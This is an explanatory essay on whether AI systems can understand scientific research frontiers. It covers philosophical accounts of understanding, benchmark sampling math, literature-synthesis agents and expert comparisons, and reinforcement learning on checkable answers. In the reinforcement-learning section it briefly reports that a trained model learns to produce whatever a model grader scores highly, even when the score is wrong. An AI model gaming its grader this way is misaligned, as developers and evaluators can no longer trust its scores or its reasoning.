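# Will AI systems understand the frontiers of science, and what would it take?

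## What it means to understand a research frontier

The research frontier of a scientific field is what its specialists know, what they dispute and what they are trying to find out, including everything not yet in textbooks. We can only forecast whether AI systems will come to understand that frontier in most fields as specialists do, and whether they will get better at condensing and explaining it as their understanding grows. The answer depends partly on how fast the systems improve and partly on what "understand" means, which philosophers and computer scientists have tried for some time to define without reaching agreement.

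Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a programming environment or laboratory equipment. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scoring is easy when the tasks have checkable answers, which are answers a machine can verify, such as a number or a program that has to pass a test. A formal proof is also checkable, because it is a mathematical proof written as code, often in the language Lean, and a computer can check every logical step. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) names pure mathematics as the most likely place for early discoveries by language models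 because a model could both propose a theorem and prove it. But a proof can pass the check without showing readers why the theorem is true.

### Knowing and understanding

*A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) points out that Bob can know his phone number, but it sounds odd to say he *understands* it unless he can do something more with it, such as dial it from abroad or help other people remember it.

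Knowing a result also differs from understanding it at a research frontier. Astronomers sometimes record a flare from a star that has strayed too close to a massive black hole and been torn apart. They needed to explain why some of these flares contain visible and ultraviolet light. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team simulated the event in 2024 and found that the gas forms a bubble around the star's remains, with a surface at about the right temperature to give off such light. Anyone can know this from reading the team's abstract. An astrophysicist who understands it can also work out that a smaller bubble with the same total output would be hotter, so its light would shift to shorter wavelengths, and can tell which of the simulation's assumptions matter and when another flare needs a different explanation.

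Understanding also differs from knowledge in that it does not always require truth. Nobody can know something false, yet physicists understand a good deal through idealised models and superseded theories. If understanding required truth, much of past and present science would yield none. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* to treat understanding as a skill in using knowledge. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the skill is only what it takes to know a correct explanation reliably. But both sides agree that a student who has learned an explanation by rote and can do nothing with it has not understood it, so they could use the same test for understanding.

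Understanding a body of knowledge means being able to use it: to draw out its consequences, apply it to new cases, see why it holds, and know where it fails. At a research frontier, this includes knowing which claims rival groups dispute and on what grounds.

### Accounts of understanding and their tests

Much of the writing on AI and scientific understanding starts from an account that the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt set out in a 2017 book. On his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. De Regt calls a theory intelligible to a group of scientists when its qualities, given their skills, make it usable for them. Scientists meet his test for intelligibility if they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing an exact calculation.

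The test makes sense because of how scientists apply a theory to a particular case. To model a molecule using quantum mechanics, someone has to decide what to leave out and which approximation will do, and that takes a feel for the theory. Chemists can't solve the equations exactly for any but the smallest molecules, so they look at a structural formula, spot groups of atoms familiar from other molecules, and predict how the new one will behave. Geologists can similarly see, without an equation, that the higher a river stands above the surrounding plain, the more likely a flood is to send it down the steeper slope into a new course.

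De Regt and colleagues, who include an astrophysicist, a chemist and a geoscientist, applied the no-calculation test to nine disciplines. It suits the physical sciences well. Neuroscience has many models but hardly any fundamental theory, so neuroscientists must be able to use a model or some other representation instead. Biology probably needs several criteria, because exact calculation matters little in natural history and biologists also need skill in handling specimens and equipment. Psychological theories mostly explain how something could possibly come about, and in mathematics definitions have to take the place of theories. De Regt and colleagues hold that passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary.

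A quick qualitative answer is good evidence that a person has a feel for a theory, because people are slow at exact calculation. It is weaker evidence for a computer, which can calculate very quickly. An examiner can stop an AI system from running code or searching the web, but cannot easily tell whether its network is recognizing the answer or calculating it. As with people, though, the examiner can still judge the system by the range of unfamiliar situations in which it gets the theory's consequences right.

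Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, arrives somewhere similar by way of the theory of knowledge. In work from 2016 she holds that people who understand why something is so have the link between the fact and its reason under their control. The control consists of abilities: to follow an explanation that somebody else gives, to give one in their own words, to infer the fact from the reason, and to do the same in similar cases. Calculation does not come into it, which makes her list easier to apply to a machine. (Yet another account, which *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets beside de Regt's, treats understanding as the compression of information.)

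Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, proposed a Scientific Understanding Benchmark to test abilities of this kind. It would include what-questions (what is the charge of the electron?), why-questions (why do hedgehogs and bears both hibernate?) and what-if questions (what happens to the period of a weight on a spring if the spring constant changes, and what if the spring breaks?). Retrieval is enough to answer what-questions. Why-questions require an explanation, and what-if questions require a good explanation and a sense of where it stops applying. The proposal treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a system that handles facts and explanations but does poorly on what-if questions would still get some credit.

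They also suggest that a field list what-if questions nobody can answer yet, collect AI systems' answers, and score them once researchers have settled the questions. This is slow, but it may be the most trustworthy test available for a frontier, because no answer key exists that could leak into a model's training data.

The plan depends on scientific communities writing the questions. In November 2025, de Regt was still exploring how to measure humans and machines on a common scale, according to Middlebrooks in *Does AI understand what it produces?* Other researchers have built tests of what-if reasoning. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents 220 such questions, 113 of them in science and technology. Each question has its own marking guide, which doesn't prescribe a single correct conclusion. The score reflects both the causal steps and the final answer.

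### From oracle to teacher

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, a group of working scientists (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They argue that it would transform science, but that scientists would still want to understand how the predictions come about. Their real-life example of an oracle was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

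From the literature, and from accounts they collected from dozens of scientists, they derive three roles for a computer:

- A *computational microscope* shows what experiments cannot yet reach, such as the behaviour of the sugar chains on the coronavirus's spike protein.
- A *muse* turns up surprises that people then make sense of. One search for crystal structures of ammonia at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of a dense phase of NH₃. The researchers recognised spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and can now apply the idea elsewhere without a simulation.
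- An *agent of understanding* does the generalising itself and carries the concept over to new phenomena. In 2022 neither the literature nor the scientists they asked supplied a single case.

Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions for recognising scientific understanding in a machine, and regard each as sufficient. The first extends de Regt's test: the machine must recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation, and must also use them in a new context. The second is that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They turn this second condition into an exam with a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a human or a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and the referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific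 understanding.

Barman and colleagues found several faults in this exam. A teacher who understands the material perfectly well can fail because the student learns badly. A teacher and a student who are equally confused will give equally poor explanations, so the teacher will pass. The result also depends heavily on who the referee is and which contexts come up. They propose dropping the referee, testing the student before and after the lessons with different questions on the same material, and examining the teacher separately. This gives one score for what the teacher understands and another for how much of it the student learns, and the two won't necessarily rise together.

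### Whether explaining belongs in the definition

Krenn and colleagues write that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and they believe this should hold even when its understanding goes far beyond that of human experts. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), which is about preserving understanding in humans, likewise defines comprehension as the ability to explain claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. Hills's list also includes giving explanations. For RAND, the more conclusive sign of understanding in an AI system would be a new idea that, once put into words, makes people say "I get it now" and build on it.

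A forecast needs a definition of understanding that does not include the ability to explain, so that researchers can measure the two separately and see whether they go together. If the definition included explaining, a system that solved open problems but could not make its reasons clear to anybody would not count as understanding, and explanation would keep pace with understanding by definition. Leaving explanation out departs a little from ordinary usage, since teachers take a student's failure to explain as a sign that the student has not understood. That sign may often be reliable, but how reliable it is for machines is not yet known.

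Understanding includes seeing why a result holds, so a system that cannot say why its own theorem is true lacks some understanding, whoever is asking. *Explaining* here means putting knowledge in a form that enables a particular audience to understand it. It depends on the audience as much as on the subject, and a correct account that satisfies a topologist can be useless to a chemist. *Condensing* means replacing a body of knowledge with a shorter one from which a reader can recover what matters. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. Most university departments, for example, have a superb researcher who lectures badly.

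### The objection from consciousness and grounding

All of these tests measure only what a system does, and many people think that behavior alone can't show understanding. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. The man's replies satisfy the people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position.

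A later version concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has access only to the form of language and cannot learn meaning from it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that can answer questions about apples and suggest what to cook with them, but cannot drink a cup of juice and tell that it came from apples.

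Defenders of the ability view answer that nobody holds people to this standard, since examiners test students by asking questions, not by looking inside their heads. Barman and colleagues add that they see no clear reason why understanding could not arise from a mechanism unlike the human one, and that the *feeling* of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) appeal to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that the whole meaning of a concept lies in its practical effects. They also object that critics never specify what machines supposedly lack. If it is semantics, would linking words to a database of facts supply it? Zhang and colleagues, who take the grounding worry seriously, warn that pessimists can set a standard so high that some humans would not meet it.

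None of this refutes Searle. Someone can still reserve the word "understanding" for a conscious state, and the reply leaves open whether any machine has experiences. But it does show that we don't need to settle that question to forecast whether AI systems will draw consequences and handle new cases.

Grounding, by contrast, could well affect performance. If months at the bench teach a chemist things that no text contains (the tacit knowledge of the field), then a system without that experience should get certain questions wrong, and a good exam ought to include those questions. A harder objection to the ability view, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham take from Christopher Potts and colleagues, is that people can game behavioural tests, and developers can fit a system so closely to a test that it does well on the questions asked and badly on similar ones. Asking enough new questions helps with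 this.

### How many questions are enough

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose a numerical test for whether a system understands a subject. They first define a scope, which is a set of questions and the probability of each being asked. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, because we would ask a tenth-grader and a Fields medallist different questions. Each answer gets a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer that earns 0 is "ridiculous". Under this test, a system understands the subject if its average mark reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very low ceiling, such as one in a thousand.

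Under this scheme, ordinary wrong answers are tolerable, and so is "I don't know". Answering "I don't know" scores terribly for 1 + 1 but very well for a famous open problem, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). This suits a frontier, where "nobody knows" is often the best answer.

Since no examiner can ask every question in a scope, the examiner draws some at random. Let *r* be the system's true rate of ridiculous answers. The chance that *n* independent questions bring none at all is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

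(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 questions without a ridiculous answer support a claim that the rate of such answers is under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1%. A few ridiculous answers raise the bound considerably. The table's rows for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions are the paper's figures, rounded, and the other two use the same method.

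| Questions asked | Upper bound with no ridiculous answers | Upper bound with three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

Establishing a system's average mark is much easier than checking for rare absurdities. A system that averages 0.9 over 100 questions clears a passing grade of 0.81 with 95% confidence, and over 1,000 questions it clears 0.875. Checking for rare absurdities is expensive. At $10 per human judgement, which is toward the low end of the paper's range, 10,000 questions cost $100,000, and the examiner has to start again whenever the developer retrains the model.

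Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a system provides the procedure behind an answer, such as a program that multiplies, the examiner learns how it will treat every question the procedure covers and can use the remaining questions to test other things. When the procedure covers half the scope, the examiner needs about half as many questions to bound how often the system gives ridiculous answers, and as few as a quarter as many to bound its average mark. This assumes that the system actually used the procedure and will use it every time. The paper reproduces a ChatGPT session from November 2023 in which the model got a small puzzle about overlapping events wrong and gave fluent but worthless explanations for its wrong answers.

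Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models could not be said to understand any nontrivial domain. They based this on examples of failure by the models of the day and did not run their own sampling test, so their conclusion is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, though their method holds up better.

The 3/*n* rule holds only for questions drawn at random from the scope of interest. If a model answers three thousand textbook problems without a failure, that supports no claim about its understanding of last month's preprints. The person judging the answers must also be able to tell a ridiculous answer from a bold one, which gets harder as the questions approach the limits of current knowledge. Zhang and colleagues include this judge, the "verifier", in their definition of understanding. They describe a verifier who cannot tell English from French and credits a model with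 understanding English after watching it handle French.

### What "most fields" could mean

Nobody can check a forecast about "most scientific fields" without a list of fields. The nine disciplines that de Regt and colleagues compare could serve as a first list: mathematics, theoretical physics, astrophysics, chemistry, geoscience, biology, neuroscience, psychology and the engineering sciences. "Most" would then mean at least five. But this list omits economics and clinical medicine, and it gives astrophysics the same weight as all of biology.

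It also hides divisions within a discipline. In the geoscience case, geomorphologists studied how a river channel splits in two and stays split, while geologists independently studied how rivers jump to new courses. Researchers recognised only early in this century that an unstable split is an important part of the jump. The two groups still differ in their questions, methods and background knowledge, and they lack a general common understanding of both sets of theories. A system that understood the subject as well as the geologists do might still not understand the geomorphologists' work.

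So a workable list would need to go at least one level down, to about 100 specialties chosen in advance. Practitioners in each would write new questions about what their colleagues know, dispute and hope to find out, including many hypotheticals. The passing grade could be the average mark that specialists get on one another's questions, since the forecast is about understanding a frontier as they do. The forecast would come true when a system passed in 51 specialties with at most 0.1% ridiculous answers.

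At 3,000 questions per specialty, the exam would need 300,000 questions, and judging them would cost $3 million at $10 each, though specialists would surely charge more. Even this would be too few questions. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted ceiling, would answer 3,000 questions without an error only about 22% of the time, so the exam would fail most systems that deserved to pass. Relaxing the ceiling to 1% would cut the minimum to 30,000 questions. Specialties could also be weighted by their number of researchers or papers, which would give the biomedical sciences much more weight. A system might then pass under one weighting and fail under the other.

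## Absorbing the published literature

To pass such an exam in even one specialty, a system first needs access to what the specialists have written. Developers include some papers in a language model's training text, and an agent can look up others when somebody asks a question.

### What training leaves in the model

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words slightly more likely. The finished model has no copy of the papers to consult, only the tiny changes that training on them made to its weights, which also store everything else it has learned.

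A model's weights contain nothing from papers published after its training cutoff, the date when developers stopped collecting text. In a fast-moving field, those papers may contain the results that specialists are currently arguing about.

Models also struggle to learn findings from earlier papers if few other documents repeat them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models did better on questions with more of these documents. Larger models were better at recalling rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

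A model's memory is least reliable at the research frontier, where a fact may appear in only one paper. When thousands of documents repeat a fact in different wordings, training pushes the model's weights the same way thousands of times. A fact from one paper gives them only a push or two, which later text can undo. Any chemistry handbook gives the boiling point of ethanol, but a new reaction's yield may appear only in one line of a table in a single paper. Although the models of 2022 are obsolete, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still treats the loss of rare facts as a problem, and one that the usual evaluations obscure.

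Paper titles are themselves rare facts. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) had models answer research questions from memory and list their references. Of the papers GPT-4o cited, about 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist.

### How a literature agent works

The obvious remedy is retrieval, in which a program fetches papers when the user asks a question and gives their text to the model. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made models depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. A literature agent fetches papers in a loop. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is one well-documented example. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes another, PaperQA2, which the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse built.

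The loop starts with a search. OpenScholar holds 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. A small neural network turns each block into a list of numbers, so that blocks with similar meanings get similar lists. The system retrieves the 100 blocks whose lists are closest to the question's, then adds results from keyword and web searches. PaperQA2 starts with a keyword search and can change the keywords based on the results. It can also follow citations from a relevant paper to others. When its developers forced it through a fixed sequence of steps, its accuracy fell. A search misses relevant papers that describe the question in different terms, and the agent can't read papers it doesn't have permission to access.

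OpenScholar then ranks the blocks using a second network, which reads the question together with each block and scores the block's relevance. Without this step, the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar dropped from 39.5 to 22.9 on a 100-point measure of citation accuracy. The ranking also favors sources that other papers have cited often, which may put a paper published last month at a disadvantage.

The model then reads the best passages. PaperQA2 has a language model summarise each one in light of the question. Summaries from strong models improved the answers, but those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were so poor that the agent did better without any. More text does not always help either. Asai and colleagues found that a small model improved when given ten passages instead of five, but got worse when they added more.

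Finally, the agent writes its report. OpenScholar writes a draft, gives itself up to three comments, and revises, searching again if a comment points to a gap. It then checks that the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a reference, and adds a reference where one is missing. This check should catch an invented paper, but it will accept a real paper that is wrong. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main challenge for agents that write whole reports is reconciling sources, since individual facts are comparatively easy to look up.

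### Comparisons with experts

Skarlinski and colleagues tested the AI agent PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper, not in its abstract, and ideally in only one paper anywhere. The human competitors held or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had about a week, any online tools they wanted, and an incentive of $3 to $12 a question. They did about as well as the agent, answering 67.7% of all the questions correctly to its 66.0%. But the agent declined to answer 22% of the time, much more often than the people did, and only about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 26% of theirs. A system that declines questions it would probably get wrong is valuable at the frontier of science. Still, although the paper is titled "Language agents achieve superhuman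 synthesis of scientific knowledge", these questions test whether somebody can find a sentence, and hardly test synthesis.

The OpenScholar comparison comes closer to synthesis. Doctoral students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote answers to 108 questions that each required several papers, spending about an hour per answer. Sixteen experts compared these answers with AI-written ones. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar running on GPT-4o to the human ones 70% of the time, those from a much smaller version 51% of the time, and those from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the experts, so Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of them to about the length of the human answers. The experts still preferred OpenScholar's answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared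 with 77% at full length. They mostly liked its coverage, though some complained that it cited outdated or unrepresentative papers. When *Nature* published the work in February 2026, the researchers cautioned that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis (Nature Asia, 2026).

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) set a higher bar than an hour's work by a postdoc. It tested AI systems on cuprates, copper-based ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued for four decades about why they do. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about cuprates, and the team collected 1,726 experimental papers, mostly from the reference lists of 15 review articles. Four general systems (December 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini) answered using their training and the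 web, while Google's NotebookLM and a custom system answered from the collected papers. Specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

NotebookLM was strongest in balance, completeness and evidence. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the curated papers, but they had also told it to summarise the major points of view, which may explain part of its lead in balance. All six systems handled questions whose answer was a definite number, but the specialists found them well short of expert level on deeper questions.

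One of these questions asked for the evidence that a "quantum critical point", a change of phase at absolute zero, lies behind the cuprates' strange behaviour. The specialists listed ten kinds of evidence, and the best answers gave only a few of them. The systems missed papers in the collection that did not use the phrase "quantum critical point". A specialist would recognise a paper on the effective mass of the electrons as relevant, for example, because the theory predicts a sharp rise in that mass. De Regt's test is meant to detect this skill, and text matching can't replace it. The systems also cited early evidence for a type of electron pairing without mentioning the later papers that had revised it. They couldn't read graphs, so they accepted the papers' descriptions of them. When asked how large the vortices in these superconductors are, they didn't find the well-known image that shows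 a physicist the answer, about 100 ångströms.

### Evidence from 2026

Systems have improved greatly since December 2024, so the cuprate grades are a poor guide to what current models can do. The kinds of failure have changed less. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare literature reviews on AI topics without telling them who or what had written each one. Machine drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 matches against human drafts that produced a winner. GPT-5.2 was the best of the AI systems. The study rates drafts with scores like those used for chess players, and the last column converts the gaps between scores into chances of winning, using the usual chess scale.

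| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Implied chance that GPT-5.2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% |
| Coverage of literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% |
| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 supported its claims almost as well as people did. It lagged most in organizing a field to show how its approaches relate, and in pointing out what is missing. The 23% is consistent with OpenScholar's 70%, because reviewing a whole topic is a much larger job than answering one question. *SciExplore* (2026) found a similar weakness. OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, with 49%, but all the systems did poorly at synthesis across a whole domain.

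Newer tools show the same pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, McGuire (2026) asked six of them to reproduce a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, that drew on 102 articles. In the initial searches, the best tool found 42 of them. When McGuire supplied all 102, three tools correctly identified the 18 that discuss the plume at length, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the other 84, which only mention it in passing, in that group. Two specialists judged the tools' syntheses largely accurate but short on insight, and noted that the syntheses sometimes exaggerated how far researchers agree. Guo and colleagues had made the same complaint two model generations earlier.

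AI does better with a single paper, which it can see in full, than with a whole field, whose shape does not appear in any one document. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews of individual articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

It may be possible to compute that shape. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, took nearly 18,000 of the most-cited papers on superconductivity since 1950 and had the small model GPT-5 mini score how strongly each one supports nine rival mechanisms. The resulting map looks right to physicists. It shows an early consensus on vibrations of the crystal lattice breaking up after the discovery of the cuprates in the late 1980s, as magnetic explanations gain support. On a sample of 50 papers, the scores also stayed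 stable when the team reworded the instructions, and most of the disagreement came from changing the model. Stable scores can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Cheng and colleagues concede that the method doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations and can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that attack it.

### Gaps and errors in the record

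Even a perfect reader would be limited by what it can access. Of the 1,726 cuprate papers, 961 had to come from publishers. When OpenScholar finds a paywalled paper on the web, it gets only the abstract, so it misses the methods and most of the data. In McGuire's test, access through a university library raised the number of relevant articles found by OpenAI's Codex from 42 to 82 and by Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79, without any improvement in the models. Elsevier now sells an agent that searches more than 20 million full texts, according to R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar* (2026).

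An AI system can't learn about unpublished results by reading the literature. Suppose that 20 laboratories test for an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them gets a false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one laboratory publishes a positive result and the others publish nothing, a system that reads every paper will find one study supporting the effect and none against it, while researchers in the field may have heard about the negative results at a conference.

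Published results also often fail to replicate. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. They did not name the studies, so readers of the literature could not tell which ones had failed.

AI is getting good at spotting faults that are visible in the paper itself. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in clinical-trial papers. Human reviewers in a 2008 study found 27%, although nobody had told them to list every fault. But careful reading can't reveal that a well-described experiment doesn't work.

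Machines can find contradictions between papers more easily than people can, because they can compare each claim with everything else in print. FutureHouse had its AI agent PaperQA2 check 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers, and it flagged an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper. For example, one study linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in bowel tumours to longer survival, and another study a year later linked them to shorter survival. Experts who saw the agent's reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of its flags. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because when experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning, they agreed with the agent only 60% of the time and with each other about 76% of the time. A flag also doesn't show which paper is wrong, and both can be right about different patients.

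### Who fixes the right answer

All these comparisons rely on experts to know what a good answer is. FutureHouse tested that assumption on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in dozens of subjects (the next section covers models' scores on it). It used outside experts and an agent based on PaperQA2 to check the official answers to the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. For example, one question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that the element would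 be a solid.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. The selection rule probably did more to raise the error rate. The organisers kept questions that the leading models got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have false answers, and that models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The rule then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

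FutureHouse's figure is also open to dispute. Its own agent took part in the audit, and a paper that contradicts an official answer may itself be mistaken. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, ran its own check and found 18%, or 25% when it counted the experts' disagreements differently. *DeepFact* (2026) argues that such noise will limit what benchmarks can measure as agents approach expert level, because a correct answer that conflicts with a faulty answer key counts as a mistake. This is a problem for the exam proposed earlier, which allows one ridiculous answer in a thousand. Several specialists would have to debate each disputed answer, and "the field disagrees" would have to be an acceptable verdict.

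### Fluency without practice

Would an agent that could faultlessly summarise every paper in a field know the state of that field? The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. He calls what he acquired *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise in the field. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and two took Collins for the physicist.

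This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that someone can talk like a specialist without having touched the apparatus. But Collins learned by talking to physicists. He and his colleague Robert Evans rank knowledge that comes only from reading research papers well below knowledge gained through such conversations, because papers don't show which of them specialists take seriously. His favourite example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research. About twenty years earlier, other physicists had rejected Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves. The new paper linked his data to bursts of gamma rays. It appeared in a proper physics journal and looked important, but as far as Collins could find out, specialists ignored it.

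An agent could have noticed that nobody cited Weber's paper, but nobody cites a brand-new paper either. So even a faultless synthesis of the published literature would have missed scientists' private doubts. AI systems do learn of such doubts once somebody writes them down, and a model trained today may well have learned the Weber story from Collins's books. The delay matters most at the frontier, where the doubts are newest. Agents could catch up faster if scientists gave them recordings of conference discussions, referees' reports and internal mailing lists. Many scientists would be reluctant to do so, since they speak frankly about a colleague's results partly because they expect the colleague not to hear.

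## Solving expert problems across the sciences

Specialists also use what they have read to solve problems whose answers aren't in the literature. AI systems have become much better at this since 2023, largely because of a training method that works best when a machine can check the answers.

### Training on checkable answers

A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate the look of a solution without getting the right answer. To improve it, developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. One round goes as follows:

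1. The training program poses a problem with a known answer, such as the period of a particular pendulum.
2. The model writes several complete solutions. They differ because the program picks each word partly at random.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the successful attempts become slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

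In a common version, the program compares each attempt with the average of its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This makes very hard problems poor training material, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. *P1* therefore filters the training problems for its physics olympiad model by how often the model already solves them. The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad.

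Even physics answers can be hard to check. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* reports that existing checkers were biased in how they handled units, simplification and precision. A crude checker might reject "50 cm" when the stored answer is "0.5 m". The paper's own checker combines fixed rules with a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent.

The method favours mathematics, programming and the parts of physics and chemistry that rely on calculation, where developers can collect many thousands of problems and check an attempt in a fraction of a second. An ecologist's explanation of why a fish population collapsed may take years of fieldwork to test, and even then colleagues may dispute it. Developers can have another model grade such answers against a list of criteria, but then the trained model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even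 when the score is wrong. Rewarding only final answers also strengthens bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

The benefits reach beyond mathematics. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two DeepSeek models that they describe as sharing the same base. One of them reasons at length before answering, and it did better in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The biggest gain they highlight was on a task with explicit rules. Accuracy in deciding whether a molecule meets a well-known set of numerical limits for oral drugs rose from 65% to 100%.

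### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs wrote it to be "Google-proof", meaning that a search engine should not be enough to answer the questions. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% and experts 70% when the test came out in November 2023, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.0% on the 198 hardest questions, known as GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. All six recent models in OpenAI's table scored above 92%, and the top two were only one or two questions apart. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index that month because models had saturated it.

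The raw scores understate the change because they include lucky guesses. Each question has four options, so a model that can solve a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 could solve about 19% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra can solve about 95%.

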